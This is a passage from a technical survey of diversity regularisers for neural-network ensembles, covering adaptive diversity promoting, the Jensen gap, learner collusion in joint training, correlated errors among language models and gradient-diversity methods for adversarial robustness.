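True-class variance does not detect the disagreement in the first row, and it cannot exceed 0.25. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of two members cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but pairwise KL is unbounded. Between the second and third rows, the second member goes from very wrong to extremely wrong, and only pairwise KL changes much. Rewarding pairwise KL is therefore risky. If the first member's probability for the right class stays at 0.9 and $\lambda$ is above 1.11, the second member's reward eventually grows faster than its cross-entropy,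 and training can keep pushing its probability for that class towards zero.

An upper bound on the diversity term gives only partial protection. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, considered the Jensen–Shannon divergence and rejected it for two reasons. First, they prove that the sum of the members' cross-entropies minus $\lambda$ times the divergence has no minimum at which every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. This is weak evidence against the divergence, because the same is true of plain cross-entropy, which is lowest when members are completely certain. The second reason is more serious: the divergence can outweigh the cross-entropy and so reward wrong answers. Two members that are certain and right have a total loss of zero. If one of them instead gives the right class a probability of 0.01, the cross-entropy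 rises by 4.61 and the divergence by 0.67. With $\lambda = 10$, the total loss is −2.05, so training favors the pair with the wrong member.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks*, measure diversity by the Euclidean distance between softmax outputs, divided by $\sqrt 2$ so that it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for two certain predictions of different classes. They argue that the original negative-correlation penalties do not suit classification, and that a later version based on right and wrong answers discards most of the information in the softmax outputs. Their method trains members one after another and rewards each new member for the distance between its probabilities and those of the ensemble so far.

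### Penalties on logits

A diversity penalty computed on logits rather than probabilities can count differences that have little or no effect on predictions. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, yet the distance between them is 17.3, so a member could increase its measured diversity by adding 10 to every logit. Subtracting each member's mean logit first fixes this, but members can still increase the distance by scaling up their logits. With two classes, for example, logits of (10, 0) and (20, 0) are far apart even though both give the first class a probability above 0.9999.

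Penalizing logits rather than probabilities has an advantage when members are already confident. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which approaches 0 as $p$ nears 0 or 1. For two classes with logits of 10 and 0, it is about 0.00005. A penalty on probabilities therefore has almost no effect on a confident member, while a penalty on logits keeps its full effect. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the member's confident prediction is correct.

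The Jensen gap for averaged logits avoids the loophole of the added constant. A member's cross-entropy is $-s_{m,y} + \log\sum_k e^{s_{m,k}}$, where $s_{m,k}$ is its logit for class $k$. Subtracting the loss of the averaged logits $\bar s$ cancels the true class's logit and leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\log\sum_k e^{s_{m,k}} \;-\; \log\sum_k e^{\bar s_k}$$

Adding a constant to one member's logits raises both terms equally and so earns nothing.

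### Adaptive diversity promoting

Pang and colleagues wanted ensemble members to differ without losing accuracy. Earlier definitions of diversity assumed weak classifiers, which make enough errors for those errors to vary. Deep networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so making their errors differ mostly means making them wrong more often. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) instead trains members to agree on the right class and differ in their predictions for the wrong ones. Because an attacker has to push an image into a wrong class, the hope is that this disagreement will make an image altered to fool one member less likely to fool the rest.

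For each training image, the method deletes the true class from every member's list of probabilities. With $K$ classes, $K-1$ numbers remain. It divides them by their Euclidean length, so that each member becomes an arrow of length 1, and places the arrows side by side as the columns of a matrix $\tilde P$. The diversity is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\big(\tilde P^{\top}\tilde P\big)$$

which equals the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. The box is flat if two arrows coincide and has a volume of 1 if all of them are perpendicular.

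With two members, the matrix $\tilde P^{\top}\tilde P$ has ones on its diagonal and the arrows' dot product $c$ off it, so its determinant, the diversity, is $1 - c^2$. For example, with four classes, one member might give the true class 0.72 and the others 0.16, 0.12 and 0, while a second member swaps the 0.16 and 0.12. Scaling the wrong-class probabilities to unit length gives the arrows (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), so $c$ is 0.96 and the diversity is only about 0.08. Identical arrows would give 0. If each member instead put its remaining 0.28 on a different wrong class, the arrows would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the diversity would be 1.

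The top prediction survives all this because the true class plays no part in the determinant. Normalising the arrows removes the size of the remainder too, so a member gains nothing by lowering its probability for the right answer. (The method deletes the true class, not the member's favourite. On an image that a member gets wrong, its favourite is among the classes that ADP rearranges.)

The number of classes, $K$, limits the number of members, because at most $K-1$ arrows can be perpendicular in $K-1$ dimensions. With more members, the volume is zero whatever they predict. Four classes therefore allow at most three members. With two classes, each arrow is a single number that normalising always turns into 1, so the members' arrows cannot differ. Pang and colleagues timed training with 20 members on CIFAR-10 and found that ADP took 744 seconds per pass through the data instead of 692. The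 added time is small, but 20 arrows in nine dimensions always have a determinant of zero.

### Why the determinant needs an entropy term

The full loss subtracts two rewards from the members' summed cross-entropy:

$$\sum_{m}\ell(p_m, y) \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar p) \;-\; \beta\log \mathrm{ED}$$

Pang and colleagues prove that, without the entropy term, the best solution is complete certainty, just as it would be without any regulariser. The determinant term controls only the direction of each member's vector of wrong-class probabilities, so the cross-entropy can still shrink those probabilities towards zero. The entropy of the averaged prediction keeps some probability on the wrong classes, and the determinant term can then make its distribution differ between members.

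With the entropy term, the optimum gives the true class the same probability $q$ in every member, where

$$\frac{1}{q} = \frac{\alpha}{M}\log\frac{q(K-1)}{1-q}$$

If $M$ divides $K-1$ evenly, each member also has its own share of the wrong classes, spreads $1-q$ equally over that share and gives the other wrong classes zero probability. The shares can change from image to image, hence "adaptive". A member might put 0.1 each on car, frog and ship for one photograph of a dog, and 0.1 each on plane, truck and cat for another photograph of a dog.

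The equation also shows how much ADP lowers confidence. With the three members and $\alpha = 2$ that Pang and colleagues used in their main tests, $q$ is about 0.59 for ten classes, far below the target of 1 in ordinary training. Rame and Cord later measured calibration on a CIFAR-100 ensemble whose four members shared their lower layers. ADP's calibration error was 21.1%, compared with 7.5% for members trained without a diversity term. Rescaling the logits after training reduced these errors to 3.0% and 1.6%. ADP was the only method in that comparison whose predictions needed to become more confident.

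### The original results

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks and compared ADP with independent training. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the members' average error rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. On CIFAR-100, the individual networks' errors rose from 35–36% to 39–41%, while the ensemble's fell from 30.35% to 29.80%. Rame and Cord found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy of four separate ResNet-32 networks rose from 77.38% to 77.51%. But in one CIFAR-10 test with the larger ResNet-110, accuracy fell from 95.62% to 95.43%.

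The gains under attack were much larger. The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images that the ensemble still classified correctly when the attacker knew everything about it. In the "Entropy term only" column, $\beta$ is zero, which removes the determinant.

| Attack | Independent | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Projected gradient descent, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
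| Projected gradient descent, $\epsilon = 0.02$ | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $c = 0.1$ | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent starts from a random point near the image and repeats the one-step attack with smaller steps, using ten steps in these tests. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that works, and $c$ sets how much weight it gives to fooling the model.

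Most of the improvement against the first two attacks comes from the entropy term. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, accuracy under projected gradient descent was 23.8 percentage points higher with full ADP than with independent training, and the entropy term alone accounted for 20.2 of those points. Pang and colleagues compare this term to label smoothing, a standard technique that trains a network towards, say, 90% confidence instead of 100%. They also found that the entropy term raises the measured diversity even without the determinant, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, nearly all of the improvement came from the determinant.

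The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, where ADP raised accuracy under projected gradient descent with $\epsilon = 0.01$ from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues suspect a numerical problem, since a hundred classes leave very little probability for each wrong one. ADP also helped when combined with adversarial training on projected-gradient examples, raising accuracy against that attack from 32.8% to 36.2% at $\epsilon = 0.02$.

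A test with five members checked whether ADP works when the wrong classes do not divide evenly among the members. ADP beat independent training under all six attacks. But with projected gradient descent at $\epsilon = 0.01$, the gain was 6.8 points, compared with 25 for three members. Five ADP members were also less robust than three (44.2% against 48.4%). The fixed $\alpha$ may be part of the reason. In the equation for $q$, the same $\alpha$ has less effect in a bigger ensemble, so the target probability for the true class rises from 0.59 with three members to about 0.75 with five.

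### The order of the wrong classes

ADP pushes members to rank the wrong classes differently. Rame and Cord object that this distorts useful information, because the ranking can reflect how similar the classes are. For an image of a cat, for example, a network should rate "dog" as more likely than "truck". Rame and Cord cite earlier work in which the non-maximum logits were more spread out for familiar kinds of image than for unfamiliar ones, and they attribute the members' lower accuracy to this distortion.

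ADP's theory supports the first half of this objection. At the optimum, a member gives "dog" zero probability if "dog" is not in its share, and the ensemble's average gives "dog" and "truck" the same probability. Real networks don't reach the optimum, but the loss pushes them toward it. The link to accuracy is less certain. In the original CIFAR-10 results, the entropy term alone raised the members' average error by 0.6 points, and adding the determinant raised it by another 0.4. Scrambled rankings may explain some of the damage, but much of it appears before the determinant is added to the loss.

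### Different predictions, same gradient

In *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020) question whether different predictions protect an ensemble at all. Members can disagree about the wrong classes while their gradients point the same way, in which case one change to the image worsens all their predictions.

Suppose two members give the true class a logit of $x$, where $x$ is a single input. The first member's only serious alternative is class 2 and the second's is class 3, each with a logit of 0. At $x = 2$, both give the true class a probability of 0.88, and their predictions over the other classes are perpendicular, so ADP's diversity has its maximum value of 1. But their gradients for the true class are identical, and lowering $x$ below 0 makes both members wrong. The averaged prediction stays correct until $x$ drops below $-\log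 2 \approx -0.69$, because the two members favor different wrong classes. With $M$ such members, the threshold would be $-\log M$. Diverse predictions therefore give some protection here, but it grows slowly with $M$, and the attacker can still use the same change in $x$ against every member.

Dabouei and colleagues measured the accuracy of three-member ResNet-20 ensembles on CIFAR-10 images with added random Gaussian noise. They used random noise because attacks that follow the gradient can fail just because a defence makes the gradient misleading. ADP was about as accurate as the ensemble with no diversity term, while Dabouei and colleagues report that methods that diversify gradients were more accurate.

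The same researchers also repeated the gradient-based attacks and, like Pang and colleagues, found large gains for ADP. Under projected gradient descent with $\epsilon = 0.01$, robust accuracy rose from 23.1% to 49.2%. This result and the noise result could both be right, because in 3,072 dimensions a random change typically has only about one fifty-fifth of its length along any given gradient, so adding noise is a poor test of resistance to attack. The noise test is evidence against the idea that ADP makes predictions steadier in general, but it doesn't show whether the gains under attack came from real resistance or from misleading gradients.

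## When training for different predictions makes an ensemble worse

In tests, adaptive diversity promoting slightly raised the ensemble's accuracy with the small ResNet-20 and slightly lowered it with the larger ResNet-110. Abe and colleagues found a similar dependence on network size in a much bigger experiment. They trained 574 ensembles of classifiers, rewarding differences between members' predictions in some and penalising them in others. Compared with standard deep ensembles, the reward usually helped small networks and hurt large ones.

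### Small networks gained and large networks lost

Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of four members, or three on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Abe and colleagues classed ResNet-8 and LeNet as small networks, and ResNet-18, VGG, WideResNet and DenseNet as large. They varied the strength of four regularisers: the Jensen gap, the variance of the true-class probability, and two versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They counted an ensemble as better or worse only if its accuracy differed from the standard ensemble's by more than two standard errors.

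| Regulariser | Small networks: better | Small networks: worse | Large networks: better | Large networks: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| True-class variance | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Jensen–Shannon, each member against the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
| Jensen–Shannon, all members together | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |

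The reward improved 73% of the 86 small-network ensembles and worsened 61% of the 134 large-network ones. (The paper's tallies differ by a few ensembles from one table to another.) These percentages depend partly on the strengths the researchers chose, because many of the ensembles are the same network with a different $\lambda$. Still, every regulariser worsened more large-network ensembles than it improved. For small networks, the version of the divergence that compares each member with the rest worsened about as many ensembles as it improved.

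Penalising diversity had the opposite effect. It worsened 56% of the small-network ensembles, while about three quarters of the large-network ensembles matched or outperformed the standard ensemble. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may reduce the members' variance, much as enlarging a network does, but they did not test this.

The ImageNet experiments used only the Jensen gap, with ResNet-18. Accuracy was 71.49% for the standard ensemble, and training for diversity gave 71.10% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 70.16% at $\lambda = 0.9$. Mildly penalizing diversity gave 71.37%. Training on ImageNet took too much compute to repeat the runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

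The pattern also held for calibration, for cross-entropy and for CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that differs somewhat from the original. However, all four regularisers act on predictions, and Abe and colleagues did not test methods that act on gradients, features or weights. They also measured performance on ordinary images, not under attack. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether those other methods work, or whether more robustness might justify a loss of accuracy.

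### Why confident members have little to gain

According to Abe and colleagues, the harm occurs because large networks usually make correct predictions with high confidence. For example, about 55% of a ResNet-50 ensemble's predictions on ImageNet's validation images had a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

A regulariser would do no damage if it spread out only the predictions that were going to be wrong, but doing so on new images would require perfect error detection. Abe and colleagues found that a standard ensemble had correctly classified most of the test images whose predictions were most diverse after training with a regulariser. That share grew with the strength of the regulariser. Small networks and random forests showed the same pattern.

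Finally, because a probability cannot exceed 1, a member that already gives the right class 0.99 has almost no room to compensate if another member becomes less sure of that class. The table compares this case with one in which both members start at 0.50.

| Members' probabilities for the true class | Average | Members' average loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
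| 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.260 | 0.031 | 0.229 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.780 | 0.087 | 0.693 |

When the second member drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the members' average loss rises by 0.25, and the Jensen gap offsets only about an eighth of that. Even if the first member rose to 1.00, their average prediction would be only 0.80. Members that start at 0.50 can move equally far in opposite directions, which leaves their average prediction and the ensemble's loss unchanged.

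The argument explains a higher loss better than it explains lower accuracy. The ensemble's loss is about 23 times as high in the second row as in the first, but the ensemble still picks the right class. Accuracy falls only where the right class's average drops below another class's.

The step from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't lower the loss with the Jensen gap either. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it would raise the total loss on this image from 0.010 to 0.233. If every member could fit every image perfectly, the regularised loss would still be lowest when they all predicted the correct class with certainty. The harm from this regulariser must therefore arise before members reach that point, or on images they have not seen.

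### Three tests of the explanation

If the ceiling at 1 is the problem, large networks without such a ceiling should tolerate a reward for diversity. Abe and colleagues trained WideResNet and DenseNet ensembles on CIFAR images with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The output for the true class could then exceed its target of 1, so outputs of 1.2 and 0.8 would average to 1. Rewarding diversity improved 12 of the 16 ensembles, and stronger rewards brought larger gains. This is the best support for the explanation, but the networks were still classifying images, so it doesn't show that large networks would benefit when they predict prices or temperatures.

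Label smoothing gives weaker support for a ceiling effect. Its target of roughly 90% confidence leaves members a little room to compensate for one another. With label smoothing, rewarding diversity did less damage, but accuracy still fell as the reward grew. That result fits a ceiling effect, since 0.9 is still close to 1, but it also fits other explanations.

Small networks are the third exception. They make fewer predictions that are both confident and correct, so if the explanation is right, training for diversity should harm them less. But they also differ from large networks in accuracy and in how closely they can fit the training data. Abe and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a network's capacity or its performance determines if diversity helps.

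A test on tabular data, where the task was to predict the type of forest cover on a piece of land, suggests that the effect of rewarding diversity changes gradually with network size. For the largest of four network sizes, every reward for diversity made the ensemble worse. The second largest improved under a mild reward and got worse under a strong one. The second smallest gave noisy accuracies, and its loss got worse before it got better. The smallest improved under every reward. A regulariser that helps one network can therefore hurt a larger one on the same data, and a setting tuned on small networks may not work on larger ones.

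### Diverse members or stronger members

Combining networks of different designs can also make an ensemble more diverse, without a regulariser and without having to lower any member's accuracy. From a pool of separately trained networks, Abe and colleagues built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four members of similar performance. They compared these with ensembles whose members all shared one design.

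When the members were equally good, the mixed ensembles generally had the lower loss. The gain was small, though, and shrank as the members improved, because the best networks make nearly identical predictions whatever their design. The lowest losses came from the strongest members, despite their low diversity. The same was true on images with added corruptions such as blur and noise. But the comparison doesn't account for computation. Stronger networks are often larger and need more computation to train and run, so a mixed ensemble can still be the better choice when computation is limited.

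Random forests, by contrast, became more diverse and more accurate as their trees grew deeper, and the most diverse forest was the best. Abe and colleagues then trained simple classifiers of increasing width on the MNIST digits to find where one pattern changes to the other. Wider classifiers always made better ensembles. Diversity rose with width until a classifier could fit its training data perfectly. Beyond that width, diversity fell and the ensembles improved because their members did.

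ResNets of increasing width and depth showed a similar turning point. It probably also marks where the networks become able to fit all their training data, but the experiment could not confirm this because other parts of the training procedure limit how closely they fit it. In Wood and colleagues' comparison of small networks on MNIST, the larger and less diverse members made the better ensemble, which is consistent with these results.

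### Learner collusion

At $\lambda = 1$, the Jensen-gap regulariser amounts to joint training on the ensemble's loss. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared joint with separate training on ImageNet for eight network designs. Separate training did better for all eight, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points, even though joint training directly optimises the loss that matters in the end. Four of the eight designs are shown here.

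| Network | Members | Accuracy, separate training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to members looking diverse without having learned anything different. Suppose the target is 10 and two members both predict 10.5. Adding 5 to one prediction and subtracting 5 from the other gives 15.5 and 5.5. The mean is still 10.5 and the ensemble's squared error is still 0.25, but the ambiguity has risen from 0 to 25 and the members' average squared error from 0.25 to 25.25. They call this learner collusion, a metaphor for offsets that arise because joint training does not prevent them.

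For two members with a shared prediction $f$ and offsets of $+c$ and $-c$, the regularised loss is

$$(f - y)^2 + (1 - \lambda)\,c^2$$

Separate training penalises the offsets in full. At $\lambda = 0.9$ a tenth of the penalty remains, and at $\lambda = 1$ none does. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the breakdown at $\lambda > 1$, already known from negative correlation learning, can also occur with cross-entropy.

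In their main experiment, the researchers looked for signs of such offsets in small networks trained on four tabular datasets, with $\lambda$ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most of the range, then rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. They then subtracted each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged. At $\lambda = 1$, this typically removed about half of the measured diversity. Offsets that vary from one example to the next could account for some of the rest, but the researchers did not measure them.

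The members had also become dependent on one another. If a member predicts 15.5 only because another predicts 5.5, removing either one ruins the average. When Jeffares and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members after training, the error rose sharply for ensembles trained with $\lambda$ close to 1 and barely changed for the other ensembles.

Offsets that cancel exactly do no harm by themselves. Jeffares and colleagues argue that collusion hurts because it replaces real differences between members and because the cancellation learned on the training data doesn't carry over to new data. In line with this, joint training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 produced a larger gap between training loss and test loss. One tabular dataset, about Facebook posts, was an exception. Test error there hardly changed despite the inflated diversity, perhaps because a single input held nearly all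 the useful information, which would leave little to gain from real diversity.

The direct evidence that members offset one another comes from regression, where outputs have no upper limit. Logits have no upper limit either, so the same can happen when they are averaged. Two members whose logits each favour the right class by 2 could move to 12 and −8. The ensemble would still give the right class a probability of 0.88, but the second member alone would give the wrong class a probability above 0.999. Averaging probabilities leaves much less room for such offsets, yet joint training fails there too.

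The gradients that Jeffares and colleagues derive for averaged probabilities may explain why. Suppose one of two members gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. In separate training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the second member's true-class logit has magnitude 0.495. In joint training it is 0.0099, fifty times smaller, because the first member already keeps the ensemble's loss down. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it is 0.058. A badly wrong member therefore gets little correction as long as another member is right, even though that other member may be wrong on a new image. This could also be how the Jensen gap harms large networks in Abe and colleagues' experiments, although neither group tests it.

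Partial joint training is less risky. The damage in these experiments was concentrated near $\lambda = 1$, and ensembles of plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had the lowest test loss at an intermediate $\lambda$. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' best setting of about 0.92 for very simple networks. Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out a random share of the members at each training step, so that the members' offsets would not reliably cancel. This reduced diversity as intended, but each member also trained on less of the data and became weaker, and the ensemble did not improve.

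### Ensembles of image generators

Diffusion models generate images, so their outputs have no right or wrong class. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, using a network that estimates the noise. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained several of these networks from different starting weights and averaged their estimates at every step.

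The training loss is a squared error, so averaging should lower it, and with five members on CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.0284 to 0.0280. The images did not improve on the usual measure of quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. FID was 4.79 for the average member and 4.98 for the ensemble. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, the ensemble's FID of 23.44 was better than the four members' average of 24.20 but worse than the best member's 21.7.

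Greater diversity didn't solve the problem. The researchers first changed the starting weights so that the networks' outputs differed more, and the ensemble's FID was 5.21. Then they trained five members on different subsets of CIFAR-10, each missing two of the ten classes. Averaging lowered the FID from 9.65 for the members to 7.13 for the ensemble, but a single network trained on all ten classes was much better, at 4.79. The gain from averaging also shrank as the members trained for longer and improved, and it eventually turned negative.

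As with large classifiers, the ensembles with the most to gain had the weakest members. But the cause may be different, because a classifier ensemble's average predicts what the test measures, whereas averaging here improves the noise estimates, and better noise estimates do not reliably make better pictures. Razafindralambo and colleagues also did not train members with a diversity regulariser, so their study bears on the value of diversity and not on the methods that Abe and colleagues tested.

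### Shared errors among language models

People who combine large language models usually let existing models vote, without training them to differ. The possible gain from voting therefore depends on how much the models' errors already differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, mostly with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

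More accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On the four-option questions, if one model had average accuracy, a one-standard-deviation increase in the other's accuracy went with 5.5 percentage points more agreement. Coming from the same company went with 2.2 points more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared 130 models, pairing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. This study also used only multiple-choice questions.

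More similar errors do not have to mean more shared errors, because accurate models make fewer errors in the first place. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

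$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The share of false claims accepted by both models is 9.8% when each has an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that label claims true or false from a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family may therefore not reduce shared errors, because it may also be less accurate.

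Votes among language models have brought small gains or none. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably explains part of the shortfall. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a weighted vote of 17 models that answer questions about images beat the best model by 0.41 percentage points. The best model was right but lost the vote on 2.5% of the questions, often to models from a single family that shared an error. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best five-model vote scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. The 92.5% is an upper bound, because *BioEVAL* chose the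 five models using the same questions it scored them on.

No vote can be right when every model is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models it tested failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was less than half that. Chen also proves that these correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail. Similarly, Kuncheva and colleagues' three-member ensembles could have the same pairwise counts but different majority accuracies.

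Diversity still helps when it doesn't make the members less accurate. Chen found that, at equal quality, an ensemble of different models beat repeated answers from the same model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the 200 most diverse ensembles, by the paper's own measure, with others of equal capability. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they gave 0.86 more correct answers per 100 questions. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to agree on any answer.

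## Diversity in the direction and size of gradients

Adaptive diversity promoting makes members differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, but Dabouei and colleagues objected that one change to an image can still worsen every member's prediction. Gradient regularisers address this problem directly by rewarding members during training when their outputs respond differently to a change in the input.

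### Why attackers follow the gradient

For a small change $r$ to an image, the loss changes by approximately

$$\ell(x+r) - \ell(x) \approx \nabla_x \ell \cdot r = \|\nabla_x \ell\|\,\|r\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the gradient. The rise is largest along the gradient, and a perpendicular change has almost no effect. (The one-step attack uses only the gradient's signs because it limits the change to each pixel, not the total length.) Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), in *GradDiv*, tested this by rotating the gradient through a fixed angle at every step of projected gradient descent. The increase in loss shrank roughly in line with the cosine of the angle, towards zero at 90 degrees.

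If an attacker changes the input along one member's gradient, a second member's loss rises at a rate equal to the length of its own gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 1 the attack harms both members, at 0 it barely affects the second, and at −1 it lowers the second member's loss. To fool both members, an attacker needs a direction between the two gradients, and the further apart they point, the larger the change to the input has to be.

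Some methods compare gradients of the loss, and others compare gradients of a class's score. With cross-entropy, $\nabla \ell = -\nabla p_y / p_y$, so the gradient of the loss points opposite to the gradient of the true class's probability, and the cosine between two members' gradients is the same for both quantities. Gradients of the true class's logit can give a different cosine, because the loss also depends on the other logits.

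### Three targets for the angle

Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but three cannot all do so. If the second and third are both opposite to the first, they are identical to each other. More generally, take $k$ gradients, scale each to length 1, and suppose every pair has the same cosine $c$. Their sum then satisfies

$$\|u_1 + \dots + u_k\|^2 = k + k(k-1)\,c$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so $c$ cannot be below $-1/(k-1)$. The same argument limits the average correlation between members' errors. The lowest common cosine is −1 for two members (180 degrees), −0.5 for three (120 degrees), −0.33 for four (109.5 degrees) and −0.11 for ten (96.4 degrees). At the limit, three gradients point to the corners of an equilateral triangle and four to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

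Three methods differ in the cosine they target between members' gradients. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, aim for zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, push the cosines as low as possible with the Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL). Dabouei and colleagues aim for $-1/(k-1)$ and also even out the gradients' lengths, using joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR).

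| Method | What it penalises | Target angle for three members | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally independent models | Squared cosines | 90° | Data unlike the training data |
| GAL | A smoothed maximum of the cosines | As wide as possible | Black-box attacks |
| GPMR | Distance of the cosines from −1/(k−1), and unequal lengths | 120° | White-box attacks |

In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) point out that as an ensemble grows, minimising the cosines between its members' gradients becomes nearly the same as making the gradients perpendicular.

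### Locally independent models

Ross and colleagues call two models locally independent if a small step that raises one model's output fastest leaves the other's unchanged. For a step of size $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $g$, the change in $f$ is

$$f(x + \epsilon \nabla g) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f \cdot \nabla g$$

which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. The training loss adds $\lambda \cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g)$ for every pair of members. Because of the square, opposite gradients cost as much as identical ones. This suits the definition: if small random noise is added to the input, the correlation between the changes in the two outputs equals the cosine, so at −1 either change fully determines the other.

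The aim is to make members behave differently on data unlike the training data. For example, the earlier members $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on training data in which the two inputs are always equal, but their gradients are perpendicular. Ross and colleagues built two-dimensional datasets with similar gaps. Independently trained networks learned almost the same boundary between the classes, while networks trained with the gradient penalty learned clearly different boundaries with little or no loss of accuracy.

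They also tested small networks on five tabular datasets, training on the half of the examples nearest the centre of the data and testing on the rest. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Compared with independent training, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar signals from the ionosphere and from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushrooms. On the other three datasets, the gain was at most 0.01. The squared cosines between the gradients of independently trained networks were 0.8 or higher on all five datasets, so different starting weights produced little gradient diversity.

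The penalty's benefit also depended on the amount of data. When the task was to predict deaths in intensive care from 1,000 examples, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711. With more than a million examples, the AUC was 0.750 with or without the penalty. The smaller dataset probably allowed more models that fit it equally well but generalised differently. The members also relied on different measurements. Ordinary networks associated high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with slightly lower mortality, which puzzled clinicians. In an ensemble trained with the penalty, one member associated it with higher mortality, as the clinicians expected. Creatinine provides some of the same information as another kidney marker in the data, which the ordinary networks had relied on instead.

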